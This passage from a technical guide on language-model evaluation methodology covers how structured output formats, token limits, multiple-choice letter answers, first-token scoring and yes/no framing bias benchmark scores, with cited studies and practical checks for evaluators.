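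Their data suggest several causes. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses on GSM8K had parsing errors, which could account for most of its loss. GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost none, so something else must explain its loss. On Last Letter, a task of joining the last letters of four names, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response in the provider's JSON mode put the answer field before the reason field, so the model answered without first working through the problem. But JSON mode did well on several classification tasks, and Gemini 1.5 Flash got much better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases.

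The company .txt, which sells software for structured output, published a reply. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the JSON and free-text prompts were too different to compare. One JSON prompt for Last Letter included the instruction "You must use the tool" but never mentioned JSON or the fields it should contain.

Kurt also criticised using a second language model to extract the answers. One set of recorded free-text responses scored 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the second model and 61% with a looser set of patterns. The extraction method therefore changed the score about as much as the format effects in dispute.

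In Kurt's reruns with Llama 3 8B, structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured output on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The original JSON score on Last Letter was below 10%, so Kurt is probably right that the original prompt caused much of that loss. But the new prompt also contained a worked example, which the original lacked.

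The evidence that structure improves reasoning is weaker. Kurt tested only one model, and the four-point difference on the 150 Last Letter questions amounts to six answers. The structured version also limited the answer to four capital letters, which ruled out some wrong answers.

Tam and colleagues mostly compared a request for JSON with a request for free text, while Kurt tested whether enforcing a format does harm when the prompt stays the same. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured both effects in *The Format Tax* (2026). Across six open models, average accuracy fell from 61.5% in free text to 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when the software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request.

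Lee and colleagues also found that structured responses were shorter than free-text ones in 71% of pairs. Models most often lost a correct answer when the format made the response much shorter or much longer. Asking for a format may therefore do harm partly by shortening the visible reasoning.

Three of the four closed models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or nothing when the prompt requested a format. But with enforced XML, another format with named fields, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on maths because it filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

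#### What enforcement can and cannot change

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, showed mathematically why enforcing the answer's format need not lower accuracy. Take a fixed prompt $x$ and fixed reasoning $R$. At each position $t$ of the answer, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the rest by $Z_t$, the total probability of the allowed tokens. If the format permits the correct answer $Y^*$, its new probability is

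$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_{t} Z_t} \geq P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

because no $Z_t$, measured along the path of the correct answer, is greater than 1. For a one-token answer, suppose the model gives 60% to the correct token, 20% to wrong but valid ones and 20% to invalid ones. Blocking the invalid tokens raises the correct one to 0.6/0.8 = 75%.

The proof does not cover enforcing the format while the model is reasoning, when blocking tokens can help or hurt. It also does not apply if the format excludes the correct answer, for example if the field accepts only whole numbers and the answer is 1/2.

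In experiments with open models, Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and expected format the same and generally got equal or better results when they enforced the format. Most of the gain came from restricting the answers themselves, for instance to exactly four letters. An evaluator should be careful with such restrictions, because they give the model information about the answer and make a model with no usable answer produce one that looks valid.

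Reasoning inside JSON still scored lower than free reasoning in many of their tests. On Last Letter, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 72% when it reasoned in a JSON field and 87% when it reasoned freely before a separate formatting step. The output format was enforced in both cases. The JSON score varied widely between prompts, which supports their view that the prompt causes the gap.

#### Truncation inside JSON

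The size of the template also affects accuracy. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard maths problems with JSON templates of increasing complexity. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 86% in free text and 90% with a simple template that had one reasoning field. With a long template that also asked for known values, an approach and checked steps, it scored 55%.

Much of that loss was truncation, as a separate test with different length limits showed:

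| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Token limit | Responses that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| Long JSON template | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| Long JSON template | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| Long JSON template | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

The long template cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 62% to 34%, although none of its responses hit the limit. With 8,192 tokens, it still scored only 36%. A prompt that asked for the same details in ordinary prose gave 54%, so the longer instructions explain only part of the loss.

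Leaving out the reasoning field hurt GPT-4o the most. It scored 17% with a template that had only an answer field and 59% with one that also had a reasoning field. The other models lost much less or nothing. The template was requested in the prompt but not enforced, so those models may have reasoned outside the JSON.

Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, and that stronger models have enough to spare. The evidence about stronger models is shaky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first scored 93% with the long template, but only 60% and 63% in reruns. Fan attributes this to changes in the provider's service. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96% to 91% on 133 competition problems when it had to use JSON, but that is a difference of only seven problems, which could be due to chance.

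### Choosing the order, the limit and the structure

An evaluator can check these choices with a small trial before the full run.

1. **Put the reasoning before the answer**, unless the test is meant to measure immediate answers. Look through the whole prompt for instructions that conflict with this, such as "answer with only True or False". In JSON, place the reasoning field first, and read some responses to confirm that the model keeps that order.

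2. **Set the limit from a trial run.** Give every model a generous limit on a sample that includes the hardest questions. Record how long each response is and whether the model stopped by itself or hit the limit. The final limit should leave room for the longest responses of the wordiest model. Repeat the trial after any change to the prompt or template, since either can change the length.

3. **Add the structure after the reasoning.** The model can answer in free text and convert the result to JSON in a second request. In Lee and colleagues' tests on open models, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, propose a cheaper method in which the model reasons freely and the software starts enforcing the format only when the model produces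 a set token. If everything has to go into one JSON object, use one reasoning field followed by one answer field. Avoid settings that force the model to reply only by filling in a function call. In Fan's test, this reduced GPT-4o-mini from 60% to 10%.

4. **Test for truncation by raising the limit.** If more than a few responses hit the limit, rerun the questions with four times as many tokens. If those responses now finish with correct answers, as many of Claude Haiku 4.5's did, the low score was due to truncation. If they finish with wrong answers, the model could not solve the problems under that prompt. Rerun some of the responses that had finished as well, because a second attempt can succeed by luck. A response that also hits the higher limit leaves the question open.

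5. **If no response hits the limit and the score is still low, change the format.** Ask the same questions in free text with the reasoning first. A large improvement, like GPT-4o-mini's, means that the prompt or the structure lowered the score. If the score stays low, read some of the failed responses before concluding that the model lacks the ability, since the software may have misread its answers.

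6. **If the limit has to stay low**, because of cost or a deadline, interrupt the model shortly before the limit and ask for its answer. Report this score separately from the score for finished responses, along with the share of responses that needed the interruption.

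## Asking for a multiple-choice letter

A letter is the shortest answer an evaluator can ask for and one of the easiest to mark. But asking for one adds a step unrelated to the subject of the question. After working out a result, the model has to find the option that states it and write that option's label. The model can get this step wrong even when the prompt leaves plenty of room to reason.

### Matching a result to its label

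*Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with five options each. A shop sets the retail price of an appliance 60% above its wholesale cost, then sells it for 20% less than the retail price. How far above the wholesale cost is the sale price? If the cost is $x$, the retail price is $1.6x$ and the sale price is $0.8 \times 1.6x = 1.28x$, so the answer is 28%.

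The options were A) 20%, B) 28%, C) 36%, D) 40% and E) 42%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, calculated that the appliance sold for 28% more than its wholesale cost. Its next and last line was "The answer is C."

This is a contradicting answer, but it isn't evidence that the model has trouble with percentages. If the question had asked for a number, the response could have stopped one line earlier and been correct.

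Such slips seem to be rare. Zhou and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 50 AQuA questions, and only nine of the 500 (1.8%) came close to the correct answer and then ended on a wrong one. That count covers departures from the right answer for any reason, so wrong letters are probably rarer still. It is approximate because it relies on the probability the model assigned to each option after each step.

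Researchers call matching options to their labels *symbol binding*. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) isolates it with questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" The model only has to pick "yellow" from four colours and match it to the letter A.

Robinson and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, found that models varied greatly in symbol binding, the ability to match each answer option to its letter. At the time, evaluators usually showed a model the question without the options and compared the probabilities it assigned to the text of each possible answer. OpenAI's Codex, which was good at symbol binding, generally answered much more accurately when it was shown labelled options and asked for a letter. Robinson and Wingate concluded that the older method had underestimated models.

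Models may choose an option before they choose its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on four-option questions that required an immediate letter answer. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activity. Right after the last option, a probe could already predict which option the model would choose. When they shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, probes at that point could still predict the chosen option's position but no longer its letter. Probes could predict the letter only near the place where the model had to write it.

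Both models are small and neither wrote out a derivation, so the study cannot explain what went wrong in the appliance example. But it makes it plausible that a model can arrive at the right option and still write the wrong letter.

### Position bias and label bias

A model may favour an option because of its place in the list (*position bias*) or the symbol in front of it (*label bias*). Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found widespread bias of both kinds across 20 models and three benchmarks, and identified a preference for particular label tokens as one of the main causes. A biased model gains marks when the answer key happens to match its preference.

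To measure the bias, an evaluator asks the same questions with the options in different orders. A model that chooses by content will pick the option "28%" wherever it appears, while a strongly biased one may pick B in every order.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, use a summary measure from Zheng and colleagues that compares the letters. The recall for A, written $r_A$, is the share of questions with the correct answer at A that the model gets right. With four options and a mean recall of $\bar{r}$, the spread is

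$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i \in \{A,B,C,D\}} (r_i-\bar{r})^2}$$

Recalls of 80%, 60%, 60% and 40%, for example, have a spread of about 14 percentage points. A model with the same recall for every letter has a spread of zero. The measure assumes the correct answers are in random positions. If the hardest questions all had their answers at D, the recall for D would be low even for an unbiased model.

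Another measure needs no answer key. The evaluator shuffles the options several times and records which content the model chooses each time. If $p_j$ is the share of runs in which it chooses option $j$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

This is 0 if the model always chooses the same content and 1 if it splits evenly between two options.

Shuffling the options under fixed letters cannot separate position bias from label bias, because A always stays at the top. To separate them, the evaluator has to change the labels and keep the order. Models may differ in how much they rely on each. When Wong and colleagues scrambled the letters, Qwen3-8B's internal representation of the options changed substantially, while Llama-3.2-3B seemed to rely more on the order of the options.

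#### Correcting the bias

An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can correct for its preferences. Suppose that, averaged over many shuffled questions, a model gives A a probability of 40% and B, C and D 20% each. Every option has appeared equally often at every letter, so the content cannot explain the preference for A. On a new question, the model gives A 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each. Dividing these figures by the averages gives 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the corrected choice is B. In general,

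$$P_{\text{corrected}}(i) \propto \frac{P(\text{label } i \mid \text{question})}{P_{\text{average}}(\text{label } i)}$$

Zheng and colleagues' PriDe method follows this principle and needs neither an answer key nor retraining. However, one set of averages cannot remove a preference that changes from question to question. If the probabilities are not available, the evaluator can ask each question with the options in several orders and take the answer content that the model chooses most often, but this requires several times as much computation.

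Developers can also train the model differently. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the bias persisted after fine-tuning, mainly because of weak symbol binding. They reduced it by training models on the content of the options as well as the symbols.

#### Biases in newer models

In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested 13 open models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, on NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions they built from random words. Each question has four random options, one of them arbitrarily marked correct, so guessing scores 25%. The prompt also contained five solved examples. When Nowak and colleagues put the correct option in the same position in the examples and the test questions, some models scored above 95%. In its reasoning, gpt-oss referred directly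 to the answers in the examples.

The models had mostly learned the pattern from the examples, so this result does not mean that they strongly preferred one letter. With the correct options in random order, they scored about 25%. An evaluator who uses examples should therefore vary where the correct answers appear.

Nowak and colleagues propose replacing the option letters with dashes and asking for the full text of the chosen option. A small language model then finds the option closest in meaning to the answer. With this method, the mean score on NonsenseQA was about 25% for eight of the 13 models. Asking for the text made more difference than removing the letters. On one science test question, Gemma 3 12B had given a letter that did not fit its reasoning, but with the new method it gave the answer its reasoning supported.

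On five real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy when the correct option moved fell to about a third of its original level on average. It fell by almost 90% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, but hardly changed on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fell by about half. GPQA is probably the best guide to an ordinary evaluation, because it was the only benchmark where the solved examples stayed unchanged.

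### First-token scoring

First-token scoring skips the written response. The evaluator's program compares only the probabilities of the option letters and ignores every other token, however likely.

Suppose the most probable next token is "Sure" at 70%, followed by "The" at 20%, while C has 4%, A 3%, and B and D 1% each. The program records C. If the model wrote out its response, it might begin with "Sure" and then choose A. The four letters total only 9%, so the program is ranking openings that the model would rarely use.

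Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two methods disagree. They asked six open chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families each question with its options in ten different orders. They recorded the first-token choice and had the model write a full response. Classifiers then identified which option the model chose in its response. The classifier trained for opinion questions matched human labels 99% of the time.

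On 414 survey questions about public issues, the mismatch rate reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B, often because the model declined to answer in its text. On MMLU, where refusals were less of a problem, the rate still ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for Llama 2 7B.

The prompt could also change the first token. When a template for the survey questions contained the line "Answer: C", first-token scoring recorded C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B. Without the template, and with an instruction to start with a single letter, the figure was 32%.

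Wang, Hu and colleagues then tested which method was more robust. They told four models to give only a single letter, and compared the results on MMLU:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy from first token | Accuracy from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

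Gemma did only slightly better than guessing when its first token was taken as its answer. It usually began its response by repeating "Answer:", so the letter came later. Wang, Hu and colleagues also tried reading Gemma's third token and Llama 2's second, which made the results slightly more robust, but answers read from the text were still more reliable. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, they also had less selection bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. Mistral usually started with the letter, so reading its text made little difference.

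Grading a model's full text instead of its first token can also lower its score. When Wang, Ma and colleagues graded the text, Llama 2 7B failed MMLU's section on moral scenarios because it refused every question. First-token scoring gave it a much better result, but a user of the chatbot would have seen only refusals.

All these models are old. First-token scoring made more sense for earlier models that had not learned to follow instructions and often continued a prompt in ways that were hard to interpret. The usual method now, which Nowak and colleagues treat as standard, is to let the model reason, have it finish with "the answer is" and a letter, and extract that letter from the text. Extraction can also fail on a long response, but the evaluator can check the extracted letter against what the model wrote.

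### What changes without the options

The options alone can give a model information about which one is correct. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right option without seeing the question, as reported in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets about 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by language models are easier to tell apart from the correct answer.

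These scores measure how much a model could learn to exploit clues in the options, not how much models usually do. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can use these clues may also ignore them when it sees the question.

Stronger models can find clues in the answer options without special training. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b only the four options for each question in three sets of medical exam questions. The models typically got 40% to 50% right.

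#### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues recommend *answer matching*. The model sees the question without the answer choices and responds in its own words. A second model is given the question, the response and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing, without having to solve the problem itself.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest level of MATH problems, for which a rule-based program could determine the correct marks. They measured agreement with Scott's $\pi$, which adjusts for chance:

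$$\pi = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A matching model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer, but only 0.72 when it judged correctness without one.

Marks from a multiple-choice version of the same problems had an agreement of only 0.26 with the marks for free answers. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but had given a wrong free answer. The multiple-choice marks came from separate attempts at an easier task, so they would have differed even if the software had read every letter correctly. They are poor evidence of whether the model can produce the answer on its own. Switching to free answers also changed the ranking of several models.

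#### Medical questions in several formats

ReMedQA contains seven versions of each question, including the original and one with no options. The other five put the correct option at D, remove the labels, use Roman numerals as labels, ask for the three incorrect options, or replace the correct option with "None of the provided options". Cocchieri and colleagues tested 11 models and counted how many questions each got right in all seven versions. The table shows results for five of the models.

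| Model | Average accuracy | Correct in all seven versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 8.9% |

Any model that makes mistakes will score lower in the second column. If GPT-5-mini's errors were spread at random, it would get only about 30% of the questions right in all seven versions. Each model answered each version only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Comparing the models is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b have nearly the same average, but gpt-oss-120b got many more questions right in all seven versions.

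Large models typically did better when questions included answer options, while small models, perhaps misled by plausible wrong options, often did better without them. A multiple-choice test can therefore exaggerate the gap between a large and a small model.

*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) compared multiple choice with free response on real patient cases, most of them with X-rays or other scans. It tested seven AI products, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Six cases appeared in both formats, which gave 42 pairs of verdicts from medical experts. In 16 pairs (38%), the product passed in only one format, which was free response in ten pairs and multiple choice in six.

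This is not enough to show that either format is easier. Six of the ten came from a single case about the neck, which all seven products passed as free response and only one passed as multiple choice. In the other five cases, multiple choice was ahead six to four.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the format affects the verdict. That is likely, but the 38% probably overstates how often it does. Each product answered each version only once, and the paper notes that the same case sometimes got a different answer on another day. Repeating each format would have shown how many verdicts change by chance. The two formats also had different standards. To pass a multiple-choice case, a product had to choose the right option and interpret the scan correctly. In one case outside the paired set, all seven products chose the right option, but three still failed.

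The experts' notes suggest two ways the format can affect whether a product passes. Multiple choice forced a product to commit to one treatment, whereas in free response it could pass by mentioning every reasonable one. The options could also help, as in a case with several leg injuries that four products passed with options and two passed without. The grader noted that the options had led the products to a better diagnosis.

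### Choosing the least wrong option

On a multiple-choice question, a model can get credit for an answer it did not derive. Suppose a model makes a mistake in the appliance problem and gets 30%. Because 30% is not an option, it chooses the closest one, 28%, and the grader marks it correct. In free text, the model would have answered 30% and been marked wrong.

A faulty question can have the opposite effect. If the list contained 26% instead of 28%, a model with a correct derivation would have to either choose a wrong option or say that none is correct. First-token scoring cannot record that objection. Wang, Hu and colleagues found responses in which a model stated that no option was correct. Their classifier had separate categories for these responses, for refusals and for "I do not know".

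ReMedQA tests this situation. One question asks for the most direct necessary step in the relaxation of a heart muscle cell. The correct option is "Efflux of calcium ions". In the altered version, "None of the provided options" replaces it, alongside three options about ions flowing into the cell. This kind of change caused the largest drop in accuracy for models of all sizes. Many models probably chose the best of the remaining options instead of rejecting them all. They may also have avoided "none" because it is rarely the right answer in exams.

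Choosing the least wrong option is sometimes appropriate. Many exam questions ask for the *best* treatment or the *most likely* cause, and the examiner expects the candidate to compare imperfect options. The problem arises when someone treats the chosen letter as what the model believes or would have said without the list.

### The case for multiple choice

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that marking letters is fast and objective. Once the software has found the letter, only the answer key can be disputed. A person or another model has to interpret free answers, which introduces new errors. In ReMedQA, a language model matched free answers to the original options and agreed with human annotators about 95% of the time. When an answer fitted no option, another model decided whether it was correct. A medical expert reviewed 200 of these decisions and found about 81% fully correct.

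Cost is a weaker reason to use multiple choice than it used to be. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more in practice, because small models can do the matching.

Some questions don't work without their options, such as those that ask which of several statements is false. Cocchieri and colleagues could convert only about 3,000 of the 4,183 questions in one of their medical sets to free response. A free-response version of a benchmark may therefore cover different material from the original, and its score may differ for that reason alone.

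Multiple choice also suits tasks that require choosing from a fixed list, and it prevents a model from passing by hedging. Cocchieri and colleagues criticize the format but still consider it a practical tool for screening and comparing models.

### When to use letters and what to check

Asking for a letter is reasonable if the real task is to select from a list, if the question depends on its options, or if the score has to be comparable with published ones. Free response is better for testing whether a model can produce an answer without seeing options, provided the question has one specific answer. With only two options, such as yes and no, a guess is more likely to be correct, and a model's preference for one answer matters more.

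An evaluator who uses letters can let the model reason first and then ask for both the letter and the text of the option, such as "B) 28%". This reveals mismatches that a letter alone would not show. The evaluator should decide before the run which of the two counts if they don't match, because choosing afterwards could favour one model.

The checks below need only a sample of the questions. Running the unchanged version twice also helps, because it shows how many answers change by chance.

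| Change to the question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Move the correct option to each position in turn | If the score changes, the model has a position or label bias |
| Keep the order but replace the letters with dashes, and ask for the option's text | If the score rises, the model may be choosing the right option but writing the wrong letter |
| Remove the question and show only the options | A score well above guessing means that the options contain clues |
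| Replace the correct option with "None of the provided options" | A large drop suggests that the model is choosing the least wrong option |
| Remove the options, where the question still makes sense | A large drop means that the model depends on the list; a rise suggests that the wrong options mislead it |

If the order of the options affects the score, the evaluator can run the full test with the options in several orders and report the average and range. Averaging will not help if the options contain clues or the model depends on having them listed. In those cases, the evaluator should add a free-response test before claiming that the model knows the material.

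## Asking for yes or no

A yes-or-no question has no option letters to mix up, but the words "yes" and "no", and their order, can bias the answer. Suppose an evaluator describes a kidnapping and asks a model, "Do you approve of paying the ransom? Answer only with yes or no." The evaluator can't tell from a single "yes" whether the model favours paying, tends to write "yes" whatever the question, or tends to pick the option printed first.

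Also asking the opposite question, "Do you oppose paying the ransom?", helps show whether a model has a settled view. If it does, it should say yes to one question and no to the other, but models often give the same answer to both.

### Separating the judgment from the bias

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the judgment from the bias with simple arithmetic. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model supports paying when "yes" is the supporting answer, and $p_-$ the probability that it supports paying when "no" is the supporting answer. Then

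$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The stance $z$ runs from −1 (always against paying) to 1 (always for it). The bias $b$ runs from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes").

Suppose a model says yes to "approve?" 80% of the time and yes to "oppose?" 60% of the time. A yes to the second question counts against paying, so the model supports paying in 40% of those answers. That gives $p_+ = 0.8$, $p_- = 0.4$, $z = 0.2$ and $b = 0.4$. The model leans slightly towards paying, but its bias towards answering "yes" is twice as large. An evaluator would report 80% support after asking only the first question and 40% after asking only the second.

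| Answers | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | $z$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes to "approve?" and no to "oppose?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes to each question half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always yes to both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The example above | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The second and third rows have the same stance, so an evaluator who averages the two directions and reports only $z$ will describe a model as undecided when it is ignoring the question.

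The same thing happens with lettered options. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave models 18 dilemmas with two options each and swapped the options in half of the prompts. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B 20 times out of 20 in both orders, so each option averaged a balanced 50%. When they used the model through a subscription command-line tool, its most common letter stayed the same after the swap on 11 of the 18 dilemmas (61%). The share fell to 39% through the ordinary programming interface and to 22% with reasoning switched on. An indifferent model would keep the same letter on about a third of the dilemmas by chance, so only a share well above that is evidence that a model favors a letter.

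### The word, the position and the verdict

Huang tested ten models in 23 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The models answered questions about 20 moral dilemmas in which one course of action breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for a greater good. The 1.35 million trials make the figures for these dilemmas precise, but they are weaker evidence about other dilemmas. The main comparisons use only 18 of the dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the other two, which are about a vet.

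Half of the prompts in the yes/no test offered "yes or no" and half "no or yes". This splits the bias into two parts:

$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

The table shows three configurations without reasoning. A positive position figure indicates a bias towards the option printed first. The last column comes from a separate test that used letters instead of words.

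| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Word | Position | Pull towards the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to almost every question. With "yes" listed first, its yes rates for the two opposite questions added up to 9%, whereas a consistent model's would add up to 100%. The model was biased toward both the word "no" and the last option, which in this order was also "no". With "no" listed first, the two biases work against each other, and the figures imply a bias of −0.49.

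Someone with no firm view could answer "no" to both questions without contradiction, because they neither approve nor oppose. Huang gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the results. The models nearly always chose a side when they could answer in their own words. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on almost as many of the dilemmas as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its word pull was only −0.03. And when letters stood for yes and no, Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer favoured the negative verdict, although it favoured the letter B.

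The size of the effect is less certain, because the software could read only 81% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes/no answers. In the test with letters, only 11 of the 18 dilemmas had enough readable answers to use.

#### Why neutral labels matter

GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary check that reverses the question and the printed order. But in a yes/no question the word "yes" always expresses the affirmative verdict, so neither change can separate a preference for the word from a preference for affirming. Huang therefore had the models answer with letters, with A meaning yes and B meaning no in half of the prompts and the reverse in the other half. A model biased toward the letter A will choose it under both assignments, while a model biased toward affirming will switch to whichever letter means yes.

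GPT-5.6-Luna did the latter, with a pull of +0.42. The pull also appeared with numbers, symbols and other labels, at every reasoning setting, in all 15 tests.

This doesn't obviously fit with the near-zero result for yes/no questions. A model that tends to affirm should also say "yes" too often, unless something about the words themselves biases it the other way. Huang treats the near-zero result as hiding the tendency to affirm, but translating a verdict into a letter might also create some of that tendency.

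The result also depends on how the evaluator reverses the question. The main test changed only one word, from "approve" to "oppose". When Huang instead rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, GPT-5.6-Luna's pull fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is not clearly different from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared in its place. The +0.42 bias is therefore specific to both the model and the way of asking, and another evaluation could find a different bias.

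#### Why easy questions hide bias

A small $b$ can also mean that the questions were too easy. Huang models the chance of supporting a course of action as

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The model's underlying stance is $\theta$, which comes from separate questions that ask for ratings on a scale. The strength of the bias is $m$, and a smaller $s$ makes the switch from one answer to the other more abrupt.

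With $m = 0.3$ and $s = 0.2$, a model that is exactly undecided on a dilemma ($\theta = 0$) has $p_+ = 0.82$ and $p_- = 0.18$, so $b = 0.64$. If the model is entirely in favour ($\theta = 1$), both probabilities are above 0.97 and $b$ is only 0.03. The bias is equally strong in both cases, but in the second the stance outweighs it.

Gemini 3 Flash had a low overall bias partly because only three of the dilemmas were close for it. GPT-5.4-mini's low bias is better evidence of robustness, because 17 of its 18 dilemmas were close.

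### What added reasoning changed

Reasoning reduced the largest yes/no biases. The bias with "yes" first moved towards zero by 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's word pull persisted at its highest reasoning setting, although its position pull shrank from −0.13 to −0.02. GPT-5.4-mini's bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting and +0.11 at the high one.

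Across the three settings, GPT-5.6-Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. The ordinary yes/no check would have shown almost no change, with biases of −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09.

Some models hardly reasoned even when the reasoning setting was on. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced none in 96.5%. With an allowance of 8,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. An evaluator testing whether reasoning helps therefore has to record how much the model reasoned.

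### Is there a general lean towards "no"?

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tests five models for the same tendency, using questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question came in several versions. For example, a neutral version asked whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void", and others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

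In English, changing the neutral version to a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

The increase is real, but the published counts don't support that explanation. For the "disagree" questions, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second option in the neutral version. But a "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, which is the first option. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version but answered "no" to the "disagree" version only 1,476 times, so it answered "no" less often than you would expect from its neutral answers. The same is true of the other four models.

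The counts also allow a calculation of $b$ from the two opposite questions:

| Model | Yes to "agree?" | Yes to "disagree?" | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

By this measure, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o leans neither way. All five rejected the statement more often in both versions than in the neutral one, which is a shift in the verdict. Counting "no" answers to a single phrasing doesn't distinguish that shift from a bias towards the word "no".

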